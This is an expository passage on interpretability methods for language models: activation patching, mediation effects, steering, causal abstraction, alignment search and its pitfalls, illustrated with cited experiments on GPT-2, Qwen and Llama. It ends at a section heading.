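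Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine, since nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. With a language model, a researcher can run both prompts. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this advantage to study gender bias in the GPT-2 models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man".

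They also tested attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each move information between positions. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because effects are guaranteed to add up only in linear models.

Vig and colleagues use activation patching. Replacing a component's activation with the one from another prompt estimates how much of the difference between the two prompts acts through that component.

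### Patching in both directions

The estimate depends on which prompt the model is running when the researcher applies the patch. Take a formal prompt as the baseline and a casual one as the change, and let Y measure how casual the output is. A component can have its value from either prompt, and the rest of the model can run on either prompt, so there are four possible outputs:

- Y₀₀, with neither changed;
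- Y₁₀, with only the component (the mediator) changed;
- Y₀₁, with only the rest changed;
- Y₁₁, with both changed.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define three quantities from these outputs:

- The *pure indirect effect* is PIE = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. To measure it, a researcher patches the casual value into the formal run.
- The *natural indirect effect* is NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁. To measure it, a researcher patches the formal value into the casual run and sees how much of the casual tone disappears.
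- The *interaction* is INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, which equals NIE − PIE. It shows how far the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for what both Pearl and Vig et al. call the natural indirect effect. In epidemiology, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the two versions of the natural indirect effect "pure" and "total". The names below follow Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

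| Case | Neither changed | Mediator only | Rest only | Both | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that strengthen each other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A part with a backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Parts that work only together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, the component seems three times as important in one direction as in the other. In the second, the component can produce the whole effect by itself, but so can the rest of the model. Patching the formal value into the casual run therefore changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that direction would conclude that the component has no effect.

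The third case matches an example that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* takes from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it, and neither has any effect alone. The indirect effect is 0 under Pearl's definition but 4 under the other. A report that a component has "no indirect effect" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the direction of the patch.

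The choice of baseline is also arbitrary for tone, because neither a formal nor a casual email is the correct one. If the casual prompt is the baseline in the first case, the pure effect becomes −3 and the natural effect −1. The two measurements swap names and signs, although the model has not changed.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the two directions of patching as tests of sufficiency and necessity. Patching the casual value into the formal run shows whether that value is sufficient to make the output casual. Patching the formal value into the casual run shows whether the casual value was necessary. Suppose a model writes casually only when two components both have their casual values. Each value is then necessary but not sufficient. If either value alone is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

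Even a sufficient component may be only the last step of a longer process. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's value restores the answer, although the answer normally depends on the head too. The restored value comes from a run in which the head worked normally, so it already includes the head's contribution.

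### How far the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head on several standard tasks, then compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 (1 means the same order) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.60 on a test of gender bias. The correlation could be much lower in larger models, falling to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about which of two years is later.

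The most revealing task uses sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for completing these sentences correctly. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and other heads detect that "John" appears twice and direct the name movers away from it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used comparison prompts with the two names swapped, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When the comparison prompts used new names and repeated none of them, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

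The table gives effects on the logit difference between the right and wrong names for five of the heads, using the prompts without repetition.

| Head | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE (of 144) | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| Second name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| A backup name mover | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 12 | 128 |
| A head that helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
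| A head that directs name movers away from it | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |

Disrupting a head and inserting its output each miss a different part of the process. The last head matters most when it is disrupted in a normal run, but inserting its output into a run with no repeated name has no effect. Inserting the main name mover's output can push the model strongly towards the right name, but disrupting that head has little effect, presumably because other parts of the model compensate.

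Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about such backups. They cite a finding that a backup replaces only about 70% of the lost contribution, which leaves 30% for a researcher to detect. But the main name mover's natural effect is 11% of its pure effect, and the second name mover's natural effect is negative. A researcher who measured only the natural effect would conclude that the second name mover hinders the task.

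A negative interaction does not prove that a particular head has a backup or acts as one. Wang and colleagues described four of the backup heads as similar to name movers, and all four have negative interactions. If these heads take over when the name movers fail, their effects should grow when a researcher disables the name movers, but the effects of three of the four barely changed. The effect of another backup head, whose interaction is close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Researchers still have to disable heads in combination to find out which ones replace which.

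### Causes that single edits miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who test one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock and both rocks hit a window at the same moment, preventing either throw alone would not save the window, so neither throw seems to be a cause. Something similar can happen when two neurons feed a third whose output levels off. If either neuron alone raises the output to 0.95 and both together raise it to 0.99, removing one lowers the output by only 0.04.

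Mueller recommends testing components by removing them when they are active and injecting high values when they are not. A component counts as a cause if either test changes the behaviour. This extends patching in both directions to cases where no matched prompt exists. Steering is one way to inject a value, so it can also be used to look for causes.

At the time, nobody had demonstrated complete simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Mueller points out that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each one's contribution can still be detected. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since found partial redundancy in GPT-2 small, on the task about years. Disabling one feed-forward layer lowered the model's score by 0.37, and disabling another lowered it by 0.52. Disabling both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum, because each layer had partly compensated for the loss of the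 other.

Mueller argues that the few causes a quick search misses may not be a random sample. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single edits will tend to miss the more redundant kinds.

### What a small change buys

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

Here δ_M is how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between the four runs. If the later computation is linear there, K is 0 and both patching directions give the same result.

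The first row of the earlier table fits the formula Y = m + b + 2mb, where m is the change in the component and b is the change in the rest. The 2mb term makes the formula nonlinear.

| m | b | PIE | INT | NIE | NIE ÷ PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

Halving the patched change halves the interaction, so keeping an edit small in length limits how much the result can depend on the rest of the model. An edit to a single neuron has no such advantage if it changes the neuron a lot. In this example, however, halving the change also halves the effect, so the two directions still disagree by a factor of three. They nearly agree only when the rest of the model also changes little, which requires two very similar prompts.

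Similar prompts can hide relevant components, because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate what distinguishes the two people, but not what makes the model answer with a country. In the task about John and Mary, swapping the names nearly eliminated the interaction. But it also hid all four "induction" heads, which help detect the repeated name, because both prompts contained one.

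Interaction is also nearly absent from some of the models researchers use to check their methods. The Tracr compiler turns a short program into a transformer, so researchers know in advance how the transformer works. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add. A patching method that recovers these programs perfectly may still do badly on a trained model.

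### Why steering does not measure mediation

A natural indirect effect depends on how far the prompt moves the mediator and how that movement affects the output. Steering tests only the second, because the researcher chooses how far to move the mediator. In Pearl's terms, this is like prescribing an amount of aspirin.

Suppose again that the activation's projection along the informal direction is 4 for a formal prompt and 12 for a casual one, and that each unit adds 0.02 to a casualness score, whatever the rest of the model is doing. The indirect effect is then (12 − 4) × 0.02 = 0.16. Steering the formal prompt with a dose of 10 adds 0.20, which is close. But if both prompts had a projection of 4, the indirect effect would be 0 and steering would still add 0.20, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the steering result.

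Adding a vector is closer to patching in some cases than in others. If the vector is the average difference in activations between casual and formal prompts, adding it at its original size, at the place it came from, resembles patching in an average activation. But researchers often scale such vectors to several times their original size, and the resulting activation may be one that no prompt produces.

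Showing that casual prompts raise the projection, and that raising the projection makes replies casual, does not establish that prompts affect tone through the projection. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker didn't survive because of the boulder. For tone, the inference could fail because of a threshold. Suppose casual prompts raise the projection from 4 to 12, but replies turn casual only above 30. Both findings are true, but the projection has no part in how prompts affect tone.

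### Three checks

The definitions suggest three checks of whether a unit-length direction v mediates the prompt's effect. The checks require matched prompts, such as the same email written formally and casually, with corresponding words at the same positions.

1. *Does the change of prompt move the projection?* Compare v·h on the two prompts. If the values are the same at every position, both indirect effects are 0 and there is no need to go further.
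2. *Does patching only the projection transfer the behaviour?* Run the formal prompt, but with the casual prompt's projection: h′ = h_formal + (v·h_casual − v·h_formal)v. The change in tone is the pure indirect effect.
3. *Does holding the projection fixed block the change?* Run the casual prompt, but keep the projection where the formal prompt put it: h′ = h_casual + (v·h_formal − v·h_casual)v. The loss of casual tone is the natural indirect effect.

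With the numbers above, the second check raises the projection on the formal prompt from 4 to 12, and the third lowers it on the casual prompt from 12 to 4. If the first check succeeds, the other two can have four results:

| Patching transfers the tone | Holding fixed blocks it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The prompt affects tone largely through this projection |
| Yes | No | The projection can carry the effect, but so can another route |
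| No | Yes | The projection is needed, but works only with something else |
| No | No | There is no sign that this prompt change affects tone through the projection |

In practice, the projection will usually carry only part of the effect. If changing the prompt shifts the logit difference by 6, patching the projection might reproduce 2 of that shift, and holding it fixed while the prompt changes might block 3. The projection would then carry a third of the effect by the first test and half by the second, and the difference of 1 would be due to interaction.

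These checks are informative only if the patch changes few dimensions. Patching the entire residual stream at every position of one layer always transfers the whole effect on the next word, because everything the later layers receive then comes from the other prompt. Getting the same result by patching a single direction would be a real discovery. But a narrow patch combines one prompt's projection with the rest of another prompt's activation, a combination that might not occur with any ordinary prompt.

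The experiments described so far complete only some of the checks. Kialy and colleagues did a version of the first by showing that their directions respond to slang. Jalal-Kamali's removal experiment resembles the third, but it set the projection to 0 instead of to the value from a contrasting prompt. Eftekharizadeh's replacement edit comes closest because it used the value that a different cue would have produced.

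### Does mediation show where to steer?

If the usual route matters, knowing it should help researchers choose where to intervene. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, tested this for refusal, sycophancy, and writing in verse instead of prose, in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. For verse, they asked a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and kept both replies. Then they ran the prose prompt again, replaced one attention head's value with its value from the verse prompt, and measured how much more likely the verse reply became relative to the prose one. They repeated this for every head and steered the heads with the largest effects.

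For comparison, they also chose heads with probes, at random, or by setting each head's output to zero and measuring the effect. A reply counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for showing the intended behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent. The table gives averages over all tasks, models, steering methods, doses and numbers of heads.

| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
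|---|---|
| Patching from the contrasting prompt | 0.40 |
| A faster approximation to patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.26 |

Patching did best on average, but with one steering method, probes found much better heads for verse in two of the three models. Choosing heads by zeroing them worked no better than choosing at random, which suggests that the useful information came from the contrast between prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues patched only in the direction that measures the pure effect, so their ranking would tend to miss heads that work only in combination.

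The experiment is good evidence that mediators are useful places to steer, but steering can also succeed elsewhere. Steering random heads worked more than a quarter of the time. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads succeeded on every prompt in the original dataset, and on some tasks steering all the heads at once worked as well as steering the chosen ones. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the steered component is a mediator.

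Another way to investigate the route is to trace the effect of steering through the later layers. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for vectors that control refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. Vectors made by different methods and added at the same layer acted through largely interchangeable sets of connections, even though the vectors pointed in quite different directions. This makes it less likely that each vector works through its own arbitrary shortcut. But Cheng and colleagues traced the connections by comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts, which doesn't show whether harmful requests lead to refusal through the same connections. Testing that would require tracing the difference between harmful and harmless requests without steering and checking whether the two sets of connections match.

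### A mediator at the very end

A variable can pass all three checks and still explain little. For example, the final score of the word "cheers" is higher in emails to friends, patching it from one prompt to another transfers it completely, and holding it fixed blocks the change. There is also no interaction, because the step that produces the score is linear (ignoring the rescaling that real models apply). But these results don't explain how the model distinguishes a friend from a lawyer.

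A defender of the mediation view can reply that the same checks apply at every earlier layer, and that a full explanation would connect the mediators found there. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Earlier work had traced how the model continues a numbered list and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had not found what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature, instead of the next word, as the outcome. Features in the model's first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected lists of numbers, and those in the one after that detected increasing sequences.

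The original analysis left out some of these earlier features because it kept only features that measurably changed the output. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some components that affect only other components. This makes the explanation longer, and it still has to leave out part of the chain, since a complete chain would include most of the network. But it describes how the prompt sets the feature's value, which we couldn't learn by steering the feature or measuring its effect on the next word.

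## The view that later computation must use the edited value

The final score of the word "cheers" passes every check for mediation, but the model uses it only to choose a word. On a stricter view, an edit explains a behaviour only if later layers use the edited value as the thing it supposedly stands for. After an edit to a running total, for example, the model should calculate from the new total, whether the next instruction is to add or to subtract. Testing this requires a hypothesis about what the later layers compute, which researchers usually state in terms of causal abstraction.

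### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a complicated network rather than a "just-so" story. They treat the algorithm as a causal model whose variables can be set by hand. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if setting its variables has the same effect as setting the matching parts of the network.

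A common example is a puzzle with four shapes. The answer is "yes" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for this stores whether the first pair matches in a variable A and whether the second pair matches in a variable B, then returns "yes" if A and B are equal.

To compare a network with this algorithm, researchers need an alignment, which assigns a part of the network to each variable and translates the activations there into the variable's values. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper on such alignments, points out that two models can agree under matching interventions without this telling us where the network represents each variable. With an alignment τ, the requirement is

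τ(L(x), after edit i) = H(τ(x)), after edit τ(i)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and x is the input. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then editing the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input, such as square, square, circle, triangle. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no".
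2. Choose a source input whose first pair differs, such as star, moon, circle, circle.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give A its value from the source input. Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm says "yes".
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the part aligned with A with its activation from the source run.
5. Check whether the network also says "yes".

If the base input is square, square, circle, circle, the same replacement should turn "yes" into "no". An edit that merely favoured "yes" would fail on such inputs. Step 4 is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the result of each patch in advance, including when the output should stay the same.

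Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in both. If two answers were equally common, guessing would score about 0.5.

### Searching for the alignment

A variable may not correspond to any set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1:

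h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is always right, since the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise. If h₁ stands for the first input, patching its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. But the sum only rises to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

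Each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees separates them again, so that one axis holds x₁ and the other holds x₂. If a researcher patches along the first axis and then rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. It rotates the base and source activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers originally had to choose the number of coordinates, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this as well. With one coordinate, the edit is the same as patching a single projection in the checks for mediation, except that the direction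 is learned by searching for one that makes the outputs match the algorithm's predictions.

On the shape puzzle, this method matched a small trained network to the algorithm with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, where the hypothesised variable was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that the subspace for this variable consisted of separate representations of the two words, so it held the information needed to judge the relation but not the judgement itself. They could not break down the shape network's variables in this way. A perfect score therefore doesn't show what the matching subspace contains.

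### The register experiment

Shih and colleagues used a task whose rule they knew completely. A model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes down the state after each move. The state has a visible part with four possible values, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The model writes down both parts, but the bit is called "hidden" because it can't be worked out by counting moves. They used two sets of rules, the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which update the visible part identically but the hidden bit differently.

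They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 11,346 examples for each group. They then edited its activation at layer 12, at the token where it had just written the hidden bit. To build the edit, they averaged the activations for each state and took the difference between the actual state and the one with the opposite bit. They added the part of this difference that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace:

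h′ = h + P(μ_edited − μ_actual)

Here μ is the average activation for a state, and P is the projection onto the subspace. The text still showed the original bit, so it no longer matched the activation. The experiment tested whether the model would apply the next move to the edited state.

On new examples, the model continued from the edited state in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8. When edits of the same rank were made in a random subspace, or in one orthogonal to the chosen subspace, it did so in only about 2% of cases and almost always continued from the original state. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

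Training the model to write down each state was necessary. The original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers both stayed at chance. A probe could still read the current bit perfectly in all three models, because the bit was the token at that position. The experiment also worked in Mistral-7B, which is from a different model family, with agreement of 0.93 and 0.94.

The edit reached full effect with far fewer than 16 of the 3,584 dimensions: one in Q8 and two in D8. But in D8, later layers used a different direction from the one along which the averages varied most, and editing only the direction of greatest variation failed. A researcher who had tried only that edit might have concluded that the model had no such register.

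### Supplying a state and supplying an answer

These results leave open whether the model computed anything from the edited bit, since the edit might just have made one symbol more likely. Suppose the bit is 1 and the researcher changes it to 0. The next move may either keep the bit or flip it:

| Next move | Output without the edit | If later layers use the edited bit | If the edit only favours "0" |
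|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips the bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The move-swap control tests this by keeping the edited state and changing the move. When two moves required different bits, the model's output matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 0.57 for Q8 and 0.68 for D8. Since only two outputs were possible, the model was correct about 79% and 84% of the time, respectively.

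The added vector is the same whichever move comes next, so it can reliably reverse the output only if later layers combine it with information about the move, which is more or less what it means to use a state. This is a reason to doubt that the edit just reverses whatever bit the model was about to write. That reading is plausible at first because, under both sets of rules, flipping the current bit always flips the next one.

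A patched activation may also carry the answer from the run it came from, because by the time a model has written one state, its activation might already encode the next one. To test for this, Shih and colleagues took the activation from a single real occurrence of the edited state, chosen so that the next bit in its own run was the opposite of what the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for Q8 and 90% for D8, and followed the continuation from the source run in the rest. In Mistral-7B, the gaps on the two controls were between 0.84 and 0.89.

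In Q8, disabling one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edited bit's effect on the next output. In D8, disabling any single connection removed at most 24% of the effect, but disabling four together removed about 69%. A variable can therefore be compact even if the computation that uses it is spread across several connections.

With the Q8 connection disabled, the unedited model still gave the correct bit about 80% of the time. Shih and colleagues take this as a sign that disabling the connection did no general damage. But it also suggests that the model has another way of finding the bit, and such backups complicate mediation too.

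In the earlier tests, the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote its own trace, agreement was still 0.90 for D8 but fell to 0.66 for Q8, below the threshold of 0.70 they had set in advance. The final answer followed the edited state in 85% of cases for D8 and 72% for Q8. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the model has written the altered bit into its own text and may be reading it from there.

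The experiment shows that later computation can use an edited value according to its meaning. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers created the register by training the model to write down every state.

### Can any algorithm match any network?

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. If a network stores its variables in a more complicated way, a researcher might reasonably use a more complicated map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, this makes the test trivial. Any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network on interventions built from real inputs, under five assumptions:

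- One could list all the possible inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, because each activation identifies its input, a complicated enough map can store the algorithm's answer for every combination of inputs, along with an activation that makes the network output that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

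Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the shape puzzle, rotations fitted the third layer badly, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the two equalities in a usable form there. But non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The non-linear maps even scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues then tested sentences like the one about John and Mary, using a hypothesised variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, rotations followed the model's actual ability more closely as training progressed. The researchers suspect that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the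 model itself, so they may also be performing part of the task.

Flexible maps can score better than simpler ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to locate variables in language models. For variables such as a city's country or language in Llama 3.1 8B, adding non-linear steps to distributed alignment search raised average accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. Arad and colleagues warn that the new methods may be learning the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

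### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps is not enough to solve the problem. The example is a rule on which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but an alignment can make one appear to.

Suppose an activation has two components. One records gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer reads it. The other controls the verb, with "is" below 0 and "are" above 0. Both nouns are singular, so the activation is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". Suppose also that the alignment uses a direction halfway between the two components. Patching the projection along this direction from "woman" into "man" adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "the man next to the counter are". The gender component affected the verb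 only because it determined how far the patch moved the other component.

Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. They found one for the absurd rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Nobody would propose that rule, so the mistake is harmless. They also found a more worrying case in arithmetic, where researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers using a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64, setting this variable to "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had fitted this variable poorly, but the slightly more flexible map fitted it well.

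However, removing the two-dimensional subspace barely affected the model's addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unedited model and about the same after removing random subspaces. This result is not conclusive on its own, since other parts of the model may have compensated. The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In the same analysis of real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

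The register experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers computed its edit from average activations for each state, rather than training a map to produce the predicted outputs. They chose the layer by testing, but they ran no search that could have combined a readable direction with an unrelated one that happened to change the output.

### Implementation and explanation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about computation in general. If physical states can be matched to computational states in any way we like, the claim that a system implements a program becomes trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that the new theorem has this consequence for neural networks. They keep the permissive definition of implementation anyway, because even a contrived alignment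 makes it possible to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim about implementation explains much.

One example is a circuit for the shape puzzle that checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four shapes. It never checks the second pair on its own, but one can tell whether that pair matches by comparing the circuit's two results. For instance, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the second pair must differ. The circuit therefore implements the algorithm with A and B under the permissive definition. But setting one of these variables may require rewriting how the circuit computes its answer, not just changing a stored value.

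Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation must also predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes by checking each pair, the child should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the original explanation was too broad. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how language models handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to predict such behaviour well.

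One experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this reply, because the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But flexible maps did work on new examples of a familiar kind, so the strength of the reply depends largely on how different the new inputs have to be from the training examples.

Parasite features are harder to rule out in this way. The addition feature worked on new problems, and the carrying algorithm correctly predicts the unedited model's sums, but so would any correct method of addition. The main evidence against the feature came from removing the subspace and examining its geometry, which both test whether the model normally relies on the feature. Accurate predictions about edited runs may therefore need to be backed by evidence about the causal path the model normally uses.

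### Behaviours without a known update rule

No known rule for tone is as exact as the rules of Q8 and D8. Shih and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary steering vectors for translation and past tense, and had to use a weaker test. By their standards, a change in behaviour after an edit to an earlier layer shows only that later computation responds to the edit. To show that the edit changed a state, a researcher has to vary the next operation and predict the result.

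This doesn't require a complete theory of tone. It requires two situations in which the same value should have opposite effects. Suppose a user sends a formal email, and the researcher raises the informal component only at the tokens of that email. The prompt then asks the model either to match the email's tone or to use the opposite tone:

| Instruction | Reply without the edit | If later layers treat the email as casual | If the edit only favours casual words |
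|---|---|---|---|
| Match the tone | formal | casual | casual |
| Use the opposite tone | casual | formal | casual |

This would be roughly equivalent to the move-swap control. Kialy and colleagues could not have seen the difference in their tone experiment, because they added their vector at the tokens the model was generating and never varied what the model was supposed to do with the tone.

The test would also provide evidence about whether the model represents the email's tone. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The register clearly meets the third condition, because the edited activation misrepresents the state shown in the text and the model makes the corresponding mistake. A model told to reply in the opposite tone would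 make the same kind of mistake if it answered a formal email formally.

But tone might not depend on a single value that later layers use. A model could write casually because many separate features each make some casual choice a little more likely. An edit that shifted these features together could still show what the tone depends on, which is enough for a causal explanation on Woodward's account. Requiring every explanation to identify a value that later computation uses therefore seems too strong. The requirement is more reasonable for the claim that a model detects how casual an email is and replies accordingly. If the edited model replied casually under both instructions, the vector would control the tone of the reply, but the experiment would give no reason to think that the vector had changed how the model read the email.

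## Whether the edited activation must be one the model can reach unaided

Scaled-up steering vectors and narrow patches can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. The model may then produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism it never uses without the edit. An activation is natural if the model produces it on ordinary inputs without any edit. Philosophers and interpretability researchers are each divided over whether an edited activation must be natural to explain anything.

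### The case for each side

Woodward's minimal criterion allows any intervention, however artificial, including one that sets a variable to an unusual value. Geneticists learn what genes do by disabling them, even genes that every healthy animal has. Unusual values are also hard to avoid, because an intervention is meant to separate things that normally change together. The register experiment, for example, relied on a mismatch between the activation and the text that never occurs in unedited runs.

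The case against allowing activations the model can't reach unaided starts from the fact that people nearly always want to explain unedited behaviour. Heating a room to 70°C sets off the sprinklers and soaks the carpet, so temperature can make a difference to whether the carpet is wet. But temperature doesn't explain why the carpet got wet yesterday, when the room was at 20°C. A hidden pathway is like the sprinklers, in that it is inactive on ordinary inputs and an edit switches it on. Weber's proposal to count only biologically normal interventions would exclude such cases.

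Both arguments can be right about the same edit, since it may reveal a causal fact that has no bearing on unedited behaviour. The harder, practical problem is finding out how often edits work through hidden pathways and whether researchers can tell when they do.

### How a patch leaves the natural region

Even a patch made entirely from natural values can produce an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with two dimensions. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take a source activation on the right-hand edge, c + (r, 0), and a target activation on the top edge, c + (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from source to target gives

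c + (r, r)

This point is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the combination never occurs. The same problem arises for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any mixture of coordinates stays inside. The proof shows only that some pairs of activations produce a patch outside the shape. Two activations near the centre, for example, give a patch that is also near the centre.

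Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on real models: adding an average difference between two kinds of input, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a version of distributed alignment search. They compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one cloud of points must be moved to turn it into the other. All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

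### Harmless and harmful divergence

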